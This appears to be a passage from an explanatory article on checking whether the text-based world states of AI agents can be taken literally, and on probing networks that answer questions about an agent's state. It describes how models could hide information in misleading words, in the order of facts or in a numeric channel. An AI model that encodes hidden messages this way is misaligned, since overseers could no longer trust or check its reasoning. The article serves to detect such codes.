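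Even under strict mediation, an encoder could produce "kitchen" whenever the bottle is in the living room, and a decoder trained with it could learn to reverse the meaning. The predictions would still be accurate, but the text would mislead anyone who took it literally. Gao and colleagues' method makes such a code less likely. It starts from a language model that already uses words normally, limits the state to a fixed set of predicates, and rewards states that contain the facts in the predicted observation. The reward does not cover facts about places outside that observation, such as a room the agent has left.

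Even so, one example shows why people should not take every statement at face value. The strict model correctly predicted that the agent would be in a corridor, but its state also included the false statement that a cookbook had been fried. That statement may have had no effect, or the decoder may have used it in a way that a reader would not expect.

The order of the facts could carry information too. Six facts can appear in 720 orders, so their order can encode up to about 9.5 bits. A researcher could shuffle the facts, replace words with synonyms, or give the state to a separate language model not trained with the encoder. If the predictions stayed equally good, the ordinary meaning of the text would probably be enough to explain them.

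An agent that needs to see fine detail could use a numeric code for the current image, discard it at every step, and keep only text as memory. Facts about other rooms would then have to be in the text. If any of the numeric code carried over, the model could store the bottle's location there and leave it out of the text. This design is also a proposal, and it would be slow because the agent would have to write a full list of facts at every step. Even in text games, training the 4-billion-parameter strict model took 90 GPU-hours per 1,000 updates, compared with 57 for the leaky one.

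### Asking a separate network

Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and train a second network to answer questions about its activations, as Das and colleagues did with their question probe. If the second network were a language model, it could answer a much wider range of questions. But like the language model inside DWELL, it could also give fluent answers that don't depend on the agent's state.

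To check whether the second network uses the latent state, a researcher could give it a state from a different episode. If it answers 80% of questions correctly with the right state and 78% with the wrong one, the state adds almost nothing to its accuracy. The questions should also cover objects in unusual places and cases where the agent has seen something that contradicts the last hint.

To check that the agent also uses the information, the researcher could apply the bottle edit and ask again. If the answer changes to "living room" and the agent walks there, the answer and the action probably depend on the same information.
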